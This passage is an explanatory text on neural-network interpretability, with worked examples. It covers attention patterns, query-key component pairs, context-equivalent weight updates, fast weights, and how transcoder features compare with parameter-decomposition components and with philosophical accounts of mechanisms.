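In the tiny network that copies a number, the weights alone show which path the signal takes. In an attention layer, however, the network computes for each text how much each position receives from the others, then multiplies activations by these amounts. The amounts are themselves activations, but they multiply other activations as weights do elsewhere in the network.

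### How an attention layer works

Each head in an attention layer has trained matrices that turn the activations at every position into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) describe what the head does next:

1. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of that position and of every earlier one. The results are the attention scores.
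2. It applies the softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The softmax raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.
3. It multiplies each position's value by the matching number and adds up the results.

Suppose a text has two positions, with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values (4, 0) and (0, 2). If the query at the second position is (1.1, 0), the scores are 1.1 and 0, and the softmax turns them into 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2) = (3, 0.5). With the query (0, 1.1), the proportions would be 0.25 and 0.75, and the output would be (1, 1.5).

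The first position can attend only to itself, so the head's attention pattern for the original query is a matrix, P, with the rows (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25). The head's contribution to the layer's output is

output = P X Mᵀ

where X has one row of activations for each position and M is a trained matrix that combines the value weights with the weights that write the output. M mixes the numbers at a single position, and P mixes the positions. The arithmetic is the same, but M is the same for every text, whereas the network has to compute P from X. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's terms, P looks like the active part of this operation and the values like the passive part, although both are activations.

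### Entity, activity or temporary organization?

The attention pattern has properties and affects the output, which is some reason to call it an entity. But it exists for only one run, and no component reads it the way components read features. The head's activities are comparing queries with keys and combining values, although "attending" sounds like an activity too. The pattern is the result of the comparison, and it sets the proportions in which the values are combined.

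An attention pattern is better described as temporary organization. In a telephone exchange, the switches and cables are entities, and connecting a call and carrying a voice are activities. Which lines are connected at a given moment is part of the organization. While a call lasts, the connection works as a permanent wire would. Weights were hard to treat as mere organization because a weight component has lasting properties of its own, whereas anything lasting about an attention pattern belongs to the query and key weights that produce it.

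Researchers also treat attention patterns differently depending on what they want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues hold the patterns fixed in their attribution graphs, so the patterns become constant weights for the one text being analyzed. Kamath and colleagues instead explain the patterns through interactions between features at two positions.

### Scores as sums over pairs of components

Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the lasting parts behind the patterns in their four-layer model. In its second attention layer, VPD found 15 components in the query weights, 48 in the key weights, 226 in the value weights and 97 in the output weights. A head's score for two positions is then a sum over all pairs of a query component and a key component:

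score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · R u_k)(v_k · y)

Here x and y are the activations at the current and earlier positions. The first factor is the query component's reading of x, and the last is the key component's reading of y. The middle factor measures how well the two components' writing directions match in this head, after a rotation R that depends on the distance between the positions.

Each term in the sum is a pair's data-dependent interaction strength. If the readings are 2 and 3 and the middle factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If the key component's reading falls to 0, the pair adds nothing, even if the query component's reading stays the same.

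Bushnaq and colleagues also define a static interaction strength, which replaces the two readings with the lengths of the reading directions:

static strength = ± ‖v_q‖ (u_q · R u_k) ‖v_k‖

This shows what a pair tends to do at each distance without running the model on a particular text. But it doesn't come from the weights alone, because choosing the sign requires knowing whether the two components' activations are usually positive or negative on text where they matter.

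They used both measures to study how the model attends to the previous token. One head in the layer gives that token about 60% of its attention on average, and several others give it a substantial share. One query component and one key component have the largest weights of their kind, and the model needs them on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. In several heads, their static strength is high at short distances and low or negative at longer ones.

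When the researchers deleted the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Deleting any other query component had no visible effect on average attention. Subtracting only this pair's contribution from the attention scores also removed most of the attention to recent tokens. This is better evidence that the two components produce that attention together.

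These results count against treating heads as the basic parts of an attention layer. The model's architecture separates the heads, but one pair of components does the same job in several of them. The heads seem to carry different information forward from the previous token, although the evidence for this is weak.

### Is the acting unit a component or a pair?

The query component that helps the model attend to the previous token also interacts with another key component, which responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks. Together they direct attention to punctuation and line breaks further back. So the same query component contributes to two different behaviors, depending on which key component it interacts with.

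Another query component's causal importance depends heavily on the key components it interacts with. The query component responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but its importance is usually high only after words like "it", "there" or "here". In "she is", it is typically active but unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues found two key components that interact with it, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". The match is crude, because a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

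Neither the query component nor the key component affects the attention pattern alone, which is one argument for counting the pair as the unit that acts. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights would leave every score the same, so the strength of a query component means little except in relation to the keys.

But that change would not change each component's reading direction, and the components respond to different words at different positions. A list of pairs would also be long and repetitive, since 15 query components and 48 key components form 720 pairs. It makes more sense to count the components as entities and their interaction as an activity they perform together. Mechanists already treat the docking of an enzyme with its substrate this way.

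Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), who study activations, also find in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that attention scores are high when features in the query and the key align in a shared low-dimensional space. This space can have more than one dimension, so it need not match a pair of rank-one components.

### Rewriting context as a change to the weights

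Attention lets earlier text in the context affect how a model processes the current token. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a change to the weights could produce the same effect. They were studying in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

Let W be the first matrix of an MLP that follows an attention layer. At the current token, the attention layer's output is a without the context and a_C with it. The proof gives a matrix ΔW that makes up for the missing context:

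ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_C − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². Therefore (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C, and everything after this matrix receives the same numbers as before. ΔW has rank one, so it has the same form as a weight component. It reads the direction a and writes the direction W(a_C − a).

Suppose the small layer's matrix W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and the attention output is a = (1, 0) without the context and a_C = (1, 1) with it. Then a_C − a is (0, 1), W turns this into (0, 3), and ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 0). The new matrix W + ΔW has the rows (2, 0) and (4, 3) and turns (1, 0) into (2, 4), the same output that W gives for (1, 1).

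The result comes with several conditions:

- The attention output without the context can't be zero, since the formula divides by its squared length.
- Most transformers also add the attention output to the MLP's output, by what is called a skip connection. Matching the result then requires a second change, to the constants that the MLP adds at the end.
- The update is exact for only one token. If another token's attention output is (2, 0) without the context and (2, 1) with it, the output should be (4, 5), but the new matrix gives (4, 8).
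- Other updates would work equally well. One with the rows (0, 0) and (3, 3) also turns (1, 0) into the right output. The formula gives the smallest update, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

Later papers extended the result to more realistic networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covered every position and layer, and corrected a mismatch between the original treatment of skip connections and standard transformers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covered the designs behind models such as Gemma, Llama and Falcon. Goldwaser's team asked a Gemma 3 model to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then replaced the prompt with weight updates recalculated for every new token. With sufficiently precise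 arithmetic, the altered model chose the same tokens as the original model did with the prompt.

None of this shows that context really changes the weights. Dherin and colleagues say that the equivalent computation is "never performed on the hardware". Goldwaser and colleagues also caution that a transformer need not carry out the learning process that the updates suggest. They add that infinitely many updates would give the same output, and that in theory a change to the last layer alone could account for the whole context. If the same context can correspond to a change in every layer or only in the last one, researchers can't use the formula to locate a part of the mechanism.

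The formula also applies to changes other than context. Innocenti and Achour write it for any two inputs to the MLP, as long as the starting input isn't zero. It could describe the difference between "The princess lost" and "The prince lost" as a change to the weights, but that wouldn't mean the model had relearned anything between the two sentences.

In an experiment, Dherin and colleagues gave a transformer examples of a linear function in its prompt and calculated the weight updates that would have the same effect as those examples. They then trained the model's MLP weights on the same examples. Prompting and training reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This suggests that context can have much the same effect as training on simple regression problems, but it doesn't show that the model stores what it learned from the prompt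 in its weights.

An update that worked for many tokens would be a better candidate for a part. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) looks for one by finding the single matrix closest to the separate updates for many examples. Dherin and colleagues tried a similar approach on a one-layer transformer, using up to 100 examples. With more examples, the matrix worked almost as well on new inputs as on those used to calculate it. But the matrix is only an approximation, and the original model doesn't contain it.

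### Fast weights

Some networks change some of their weights while they process a text. Irie and Gershman trace the idea to the 1980s, when researchers such as Christoph von der Malsburg criticized neural networks for having fixed weights. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut proposed combining slow weights with fast ones. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system in which one network learns to program another's weights. The first network's slow weights stay fixed after training, but the fast weights it produces for the second change with every input.

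Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that some forms of attention are equivalent to such a system. The simplest case is attention without the softmax. If K and V contain the keys and values so far as columns, and q is the current query, the output is

V(Kᵀq) = (VKᵀ)q

The left side computes the scores and uses them to combine the values. The right side first builds a matrix from the keys and values, and then applies it to the query as if it were a weight matrix. Each new token adds one rank-one matrix to it:

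F_new = F_old + vkᵀ

With the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values (4, 0) and (0, 2), F has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 2). It turns the query (1.1, 0) into (4.4, 0). The other method computes the scores 1.1 and 0, then adds 1.1 × (4, 0) and 0 × (0, 2), which also gives (4.4, 0).

F also works for every later query until the next token changes it, unlike an update from Dherin and colleagues' formula. The softmax prevents this rearrangement in ordinary transformers, because it has to combine the scores for a particular query before the head can add up the values. But Irie and Gershman list several recent designs, including DeltaNet and Mamba2, that maintain such a matrix, with different rules for updating it.

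Irie and Gershman explain that the same transformer can run in both forms if it has a suitable replacement for the softmax. In training, it can use the attention form, which processes all the positions in parallel. When it generates text, it can use the fast-weight form, which doesn't need a growing list of keys and values. The hardware computes attention scores in the first form and stores a changing weight matrix in the second, but the network turns the same inputs into the same outputs.

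### Fixed for how long, and in which description?

Fast weights make the argument from change look even less plausible. If only things that change could be parts, the fast weights would be parts but the slow weights that produce them would not. The fast weights would also stop being parts whenever the network switched to the attention form.

Montévil and Mossio's idea of a constraint fits these cases better because it is always relative to a time scale. A fast-weight matrix stays the same while it acts on one query and changes when the next token arrives. An attention pattern stays the same while the head combines the values, so even activations can be a constraint for that step.

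What counts as a weight also depends on how researchers write the computation, and they can rewrite trained weights as attention. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses the fact that a matrix built by adding up rank-one matrices is equivalent to softmax-free attention over the pairs of lists that define them. One step of learning adds a rank-one matrix to the weights. In the earlier example of learning, a step on the training input (1, 0) raised the small layer's upper-left weight from 2 to 2.2. This is the same as keeping the old weights and storing a key, (1, 0), and a value, (0.2, 0). On the new input (1, 1), the key's score is 1, so attention adds (0.2, 0) to the old output of (2, 4), which gives (2.2, 4), the same output as the updated matrix.

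So a trained matrix can be described as a memory of training inputs, and a memory of the current text can be described as a matrix, but such descriptions don't necessarily identify parts equally well. The query component for linking verbs and a weight update equivalent to a context could both be called weights, but the query component exists before a text arrives, and researchers can delete it and see what happens on other texts. To find the weight update, they first have to calculate the activations it replaces, and the next token needs a different update.

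## Do the two decompositions describe one mechanism or two?

Training a transcoder on a language model produces a long list of activation features, and running VPD on the same model produces a long list of weight components. Each list accounts for much of what the model does. The lists might contain the same parts, or they might divide the model up differently.

### Four possible answers

The simplest possibility is that the features and the components are the same parts under different names. They would then match one to one, and deleting a component would have the same effect on every input as deleting its feature.

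Another possibility is that the two decompositions describe one mechanism, with weight components as its entities and feature activations as its activities. If so, researchers can calculate the activations from the components and the input. But they can't reliably infer the components from recorded activations, because different components could have produced the same activations on those inputs. The two decompositions could also have different numbers of parts, since one component can carry out several activities.

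The two lists could also describe one mechanism but divide it differently. Counties and river basins both cover a whole country, but a county can include parts of several basins. Both lists would then predict the network's outputs well, but each feature would overlap with many components and each component with many features, so they couldn't be matched one to one even with perfect data.

Finally, the two decompositions could describe two mechanisms. Researchers should then be able to stop one and leave the other running. They can't do this within a single forward pass, because deleting a component from the weights has exactly the same effect as subtracting what it writes from the activations. But a transcoder is a small network with its own weights, so it could produce a model's outputs by a mechanism that the model doesn't have.

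### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall argues that mechanist philosophers of science have no rule for deciding which of two competing ways to divide a mechanism into parts is right. The example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter when exposed to neurotransmitter. The textbook explanation describes receptors, channels, ions and a membrane. A rival explanation divides the cell into four chunks of equal length, running from the dendrites, where signals arrive, to the end of the axon, where they leave. The neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases more neurotransmitter. This explanation is true and follows the order of causes, but no biologist would accept quarter-neurons as parts.

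Franklin-Hall checks whether the conditions that mechanists place on good parts exclude them:

- **Several independent instruments should detect the part.** But an electron micrograph shows only how dense the material is at each place, and the scientist who reads it supplies the division into parts. Instruments can measure the properties of a quarter-neuron as well as those of a channel.
- **Changing the part should change something else.** Changing a quarter-neuron does.
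- **The part should exist under normal conditions, not just in a contrived experiment.** Quarter-neurons do.
- **The part should have stable properties.** If any stable property is enough, quarter-neurons pass. If only the most stable properties count, biologists would have to give up proteins, which fall apart when the acidity changes, and describe everything in terms of basic physics. Franklin-Hall also tries a compromise, on which a part's relevant properties must be as stable as the behavior they explain. Quarter-neurons pass this too.
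- **The part and the whole should be mutually manipulable.** Exposing the cell to neurotransmitter changes what each quarter does, and changing a quarter can change what the cell releases.

Franklin-Hall objects that if good parts were simply those that scientists accept, philosophers would only be reporting what scientists do. This definition also wouldn't help with neural networks, because researchers disagree about what the parts are.

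The quarter-neuron problem also arises in artificial networks. Component A of the small layer reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 1). Someone could cut it into two identical halves, each reading (1, 0) and writing (1, 0.5). Deleting either half changes the output, and changing the input changes what each half does, so the halves pass the same tests as A. In practice, the preference for using few components excludes them, since every input that needs one half also needs the other. Sparsity therefore rules out divisions that the mechanists' conditions allow. How well this works depends on whether the sparsest division of a network is also the one the network uses.

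### A transcoder as a way of splitting weights

The best evidence that the two decompositions are the same is a short derivation in which Cao and colleagues turn their own method, ASPD, into a transcoder. In ASPD, a component that reads v and writes u adds (v·x)u to a matrix's output when its gate is 1. The derivation makes four choices:

1. The encoder reads the same activations, x, as the weight matrix.
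2. Each feature's row in the encoder is the component's reading direction, and its direction in the decoder is the writing direction.
3. The gate is 1 whenever v·x is positive.
4. Training drops the requirement to reconstruct x and keeps only the requirement to reproduce the matrix's output.

Each component then adds ReLU(v·x)u, as a transcoder feature does if we ignore the constants in the encoder and decoder. Cao and colleagues conclude that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method.

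This result is narrower than it seems, because the derivation applies to a transcoder for one matrix, whereas researchers usually train a transcoder to replace a whole MLP. An MLP has two matrices with a nonlinearity between them, so the features can't be pieces of a single matrix. Cao and colleagues also use "parameter decomposition" for methods whose components don't have to add up to the weights.

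In the small layer, the matrix W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), so it turns (−1, 0) into (−2, −1). A transcoder feature that reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 1) outputs zero for this input, because its reading is −1 and the ReLU sets that to zero. The transcoder needs another feature that reads (−1, 0) and writes (−2, −1). It also needs two features for component B, which reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 3). These four features reproduce the layer exactly on every input. But the features that read (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same matrix, with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), because the two minus signs cancel. The same is true of the two features for component B, so the four matrices add up to twice W, with the rows (4, 0) and (2, 6).

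So a perfect transcoder for this layer has four features, while the weights have two components. A is most naturally described as one entity with two activities, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. This fits the view that components are entities and features describe what those entities do, but not the view that the two lists are different names for the same parts.

### Swapping the words

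Supporters of parameter decomposition sometimes define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, and conclude that mechanisms, not features, are the fundamental units of a network. Critics have replied by rewriting this argument with "activation" in place of "parameter". If a mechanism is a circuit of activation features, a feature is still a property of the input that activates a mechanism, and mechanisms are still the fundamental units. The two approaches would then differ only in whether researchers decompose weights or activations.

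Supporters of parameter decomposition answer that they expected a resemblance, because the method keeps most of the ideas behind activation decomposition and tries to fix its particular failures. They expect it to reduce the confusion over words like "feature", "representation" and "circuit", but they don't claim that it is already a new paradigm.

The rewritten argument shows that the definition can't settle which units are fundamental, because either side can adopt it. But it doesn't show that the methods are equivalent, because they differ in one requirement. Weight components have to add up to one fixed set of weights, while features have to add up to the activations, which differ for every input. Many sets of directions can fit those activations about equally well.

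Critics also question how much is achieved by requiring the components to add up to the weights. Supporters say this ensures that no mechanism is missing, but researchers might explain many small components and be left with a large one that they can't explain. That would be little better than the unexplained corrections in an attribution graph. Another objection is that two mechanisms might each need the full value of the same weight, as the two features that need all of A do. The weight is too small to supply both separately, so parameter decomposition has to treat them as one component with two jobs. That seems right for A, but if most of a network's weights were like this, the method would return something close to the whole network as a single component.

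### Longer lists of features

If the two lists contained the same parts under different names, they would be the same length. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their small language model's VPD components with the features of ordinary and cross-layer transcoders, counting a component or feature as live if it was active at least once in a million tokens. Nearly all the transcoder features were live whether the capacity was about 4,000 or 32,000, so the number of live features grew almost in proportion to capacity. The number of live VPD components stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 whatever the capacity. The number of live transcoder features therefore depends on the capacity researchers choose, and any match with the number of components would be a coincidence.

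A larger transcoder may find real features that the smaller one missed, or it may divide the same features more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a feature for punctuation might become separate features for commas, colons and brackets. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues matched each feature in the small transcoder with any feature in the large one whose writing direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own. Of the small ordinary transcoder's features, 57.0% had more than one match, so much of the growth was splitting. Only 2.7% of the components in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

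The 2.7% is weaker evidence than it looks that VPD doesn't split components. Even when two VPD runs differ only in their random starting values, their closest writing directions have an average similarity of 0.48, just below the cutoff for a match, and a component without one match can't have two. VPD's stable count is better evidence.

Transcoders do better than VPD on whether the same items recur. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained small transcoders several times on this model:

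| Method | Average similarity to closest counterpart in another run |
|---|---|
| Transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| Transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |

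We would expect real parts to be stable in both number and identity. VPD's parts are stable in number, and the features of small transcoders trained in the usual way come closer to being stable in identity. This may not hold for larger transcoders, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that only about 2% of features recurred in transcoders with a million features.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how significant these similarities are. They suspect that a network may have no single correct decomposition but "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all faithful to how it works. If they are right, parameter decomposition alone can divide one mechanism in different ways, even without comparing components with features.

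It is also unclear whether the stable count would hold in larger models. Cao and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of tokens that activate two components, from 0 (no shared tokens) to 1 (identical sets). In Gemma-2-2B, the average overlap was 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD. If components respond to many of the same tokens, the number of components is a poor measure of how many different functions they perform.

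### Which description is shorter?

If two explanations are equally accurate, the one that needs fewer parts is usually preferable. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLPs with sparse versions and measured how much the prediction error rose. Counting the parts fairly was difficult. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, while VPD needs components from two matrices for each MLP. They therefore counted in three ways:

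- active features or components per encoder or matrix
- active features or components per reconstructed MLP output
- the total number of weights in the active features or components

By all three measures, VPD had a smaller rise in error than the transcoders for the same number of active parts.

The comparison favored VPD because it trains its components to preserve the model's final output, whereas the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final output. During training, each transcoder could take as input either the original model's activations or those of the altered model, which contain errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows the rise in prediction error for each version, tested under both conditions.

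| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoder trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

When the objectives are matched, VPD no longer performs better in every comparison. On original activations, a transcoder with 16 active features per layer raised the error by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders fail badly under the condition they weren't trained for, while VPD's results barely change.

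Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained on activations containing errors from earlier transcoders learns to compensate for those errors. The original model makes no such errors, so it has no mechanism for correcting them. In this case there are two mechanisms, one in the model and one in its replacement. Transcoders trained to replace one layer at a time are less fragile. Each raises the error by only 0.13 to 0.19 by itself, though all four together raise it by 0.56 to 0.99.

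Training the transcoders to reproduce the final output also made them harder to interpret than VPD's components, whereas those trained on each layer's output were about as easy to interpret. Which decomposition is briefer depends on what researchers train each method to reproduce, so brevity alone doesn't favor either kind.

### A table of overlaps

A more direct test would compare features and components one by one. For a given weight matrix, it would use a table with a row for each of the matrix's components and a column for each feature in the activations that the matrix reads. Each cell would contain the dot product of the component's reading direction and the feature's direction. This is the component's reading when only that feature is present, at strength 1.

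If every row and every column has exactly one entry that isn't zero, each component reads one feature and no two components read the same one. The lists then match, and the components and features could be the same parts under two names. If most cells have large entries, the lists carve the network differently. For the small layer, with features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the split into A and B gives a perfect match:

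| Component | Feature along (1, 0) | Feature along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

With the other split, into C and D, the feature along (1, 0) has entries for both components, and D has entries for both features.

Real tables would be harder to read. In superposition, a component also has small readings for features that overlap with its own, so the table has extra entries even when the lists match perfectly. Researchers could count an entry only if the component is causally important when the feature is present. The table might also contain dense blocks. Two components that the network always needs together can point along any pair of directions in their plane, so each may overlap with both features in that plane. If there are no entries outside the blocks, the lists still match, but group by group.

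Even a perfect match between features and components would not show whether a feature and its component are one part with two names or an entity and what it does, because that depends on what features are. For now, it seems safest to treat a feature's activation as a state of the network. A perfect match would then pair each lasting component with the state that activates it.

Cao and colleagues' editing test gives some idea of what such a table would look like for the directions that components write. If each component wrote to one feature, nearly all of the change should have fallen on the chosen feature. In GPT-2 small, only about 4% of it did for ASPD and less than 2% for VPD. Even allowing for features with similar meanings and for deletions of up to 50 components at a time, these figures suggest a dense table more than a sparse one.

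### When both methods agree and both are wrong

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the methods had found the parts the network uses. Suppose that one number in a layer represents color, with 1 for red and −1 for blue, and another represents shape, with 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. A red square is then (1, 1), a red circle (1, −1), a blue square (−1, 1) and a blue circle (−1, −1). The next matrix passes both numbers on unchanged, and later layers read color and shape separately. The obvious split has a component for each:

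- The color component reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 0).
- The shape component reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 1).

Another split follows the diagonals:

- The rising component reads (1, 1) and writes (0.5, 0.5).
- The falling component reads (1, −1) and writes (0.5, −0.5).

In both splits, the components add up to the matrix. On a red square, the color and shape components both have a reading of 1, so the network needs both. The rising component has a reading of 2 and writes (1, 1), which is the whole output, while the falling component has a reading of 0. A red circle needs only the falling component. Blue circles and blue squares work the same way with the signs reversed. Every input therefore needs two components in the color and shape split but only one in the diagonal split.

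Parameter decomposition would choose the diagonals. Shrinking the diagonal component with a reading of 0 never changes the output, so neither random nor adversarial deletions would count against this split. VPD's penalty on frequent use strengthens this preference. On one example of each kind of object, the color and shape components are each needed four times, so together they add 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6, to the penalty before averaging. The diagonal components are each needed twice, so together they add 2 × 2 × log₂ 3, or about 6.3.

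A sparse autoencoder would make the same choice. As with the earlier example of blue and red squares and circles, it pays a lower penalty for a single combined feature than for separate features for color and shape. Its four features would point along the diagonals, with length 1, and the table of overlaps would look like this:

| Component | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
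| Rising | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Falling | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Color | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Shape | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Each feature overlaps with exactly one diagonal component, and each diagonal component has one feature for its positive readings and one for its negative readings. Both methods are biased toward sparse descriptions, which produced the same error in each. Researchers who saw the first two rows might well mistake this agreement for confirmation by two independent methods. The rows for the components that match what later layers use are dense.

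A different set of inputs could correct the mistake. A red object with no particular shape would be (1, 0), which needs only the color component in one split but both diagonal components in the other. If such inputs were more common than those with both a color and a shape, the split by color and shape would be sparser. Researchers could also compare what one matrix writes with what a later one reads. Suppose a later matrix uses only color, so its one component has to read the direction (1, 0). That direction has a dot product of 0.5 with what each diagonal component writes, but dot products of 1 and 0 with what the color and shape components write. The split by color and shape therefore fits the later layer better.

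Activation decomposition looks for short descriptions of activations, and VPD looks for short descriptions of the weights a network needs. Researchers want a short description of the computation, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that both methods only approximate this.

### The same mechanism in two networks

One can also ask when two separate networks have the same mechanism. Biologists say two people's hearts work by the same mechanism even though no two hearts are exactly alike. Networks with different weights can still compute exactly the same function.

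Suppose a ReLU neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. For an input of 1, its activation is 2 and it contributes 6 to the output. If we multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the activation becomes 20, but the contribution is still 20 × 0.3 = 6. The contribution stays the same for every input and every positive factor, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The weights and activations have both changed, but each part of the network still does the same job, so comparing either set of numbers directly would wrongly suggest two mechanisms.

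Paul Churchland faced a version of this problem in *On the nature of theories* (1989), his attempt to describe scientific theories in terms of brains and neural networks. If a person's theory of the world were the exact strength of every connection in their brain, no two people would hold the same theory. Churchland therefore focused on how the weights divide up the activation space. Two networks with different weights can divide it in the same way, for example into one region per category. *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese study of this view, explains that the activation space of a network trained to recognize faces would be its conceptual framework for human faces. In later work, Churchland called a theory a "sculpted activation-space".

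The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland had only moved the problem from comparing concepts to comparing dimensions. We can't say that two concepts have the same position in two activation spaces until we know that the dimensions of the spaces mean the same thing. Two networks have different neurons, and often different numbers of them, so there is no obvious way to match the dimensions.

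Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that nobody needs to match the dimensions. They proposed comparing the distances between points instead:

1. Give both networks the same inputs and record the activations for each.
2. In each network, calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. With m inputs, there are m(m − 1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

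The correlation is 1 if one network's points are a shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly enlarged copy of the other's. The two networks can have different numbers of neurons.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, which gives 196,251 distances per network. Each sample consisted of 12 measurements of light at different wavelengths. They presented the samples in four ways:

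- as 12 numbers between 0 and 1
- as 96 binary digits
- as Gaussian patterns, in which five units represent each measurement by a bump of activity
- as three digits giving the sample's place in the data set, where samples of the same color came one after another

For each of these, they trained five networks with three hidden neurons from different random weights.

Correlations were above 0.87 between networks trained on the same version of the inputs, and above 0.8 between networks trained on the decimal, binary and Gaussian versions. They were somewhat lower between these networks and those that received only the sample's place in the data set. Laakso and Cottrell again found similar activations in a further experiment with different numbers of hidden neurons.

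Some of this similarity was already in the inputs. The distances between samples in the decimal and Gaussian versions had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training, so it isn't surprising that those networks agreed. The binary version is a better test, since its correlation with the other two was only about 0.6 in the inputs and rose to more than 0.8 in the hidden neurons. All the networks also had to produce the same five labels, which tends to place samples of the same color close together. Even so, the results support Churchland's point that different weights can lead to similar activations. A network with 96 inputs and one with 12 have weight matrices of different sizes, so their weights can't simply be compared entry by entry.

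But rescaling neurons can still change the distances. Suppose that three inputs produce the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in two ReLU neurons, so the distances are 1, 1 and 1.41. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the activations to (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1). The distances are now 10, 1 and 10.05, and their correlation with the original distances is only about 0.5, although the two networks compute the same function.

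The method can also make different mechanisms look the same. It became widely known in neuroscience through representational similarity analysis. Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini, who name Laakso and Cottrell's work among the forerunners of that analysis, used it to compare activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain, in monkeys and humans. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanisms.

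If every red object in a data set is a square and every blue object is a circle, one network could sort the objects by color and another by shape. Their activations could be identical on every object, even though the first network's weights detect color and the second's detect shape. Researchers could tell the networks apart by testing them on a red circle, but without one they would have to look at the weights.
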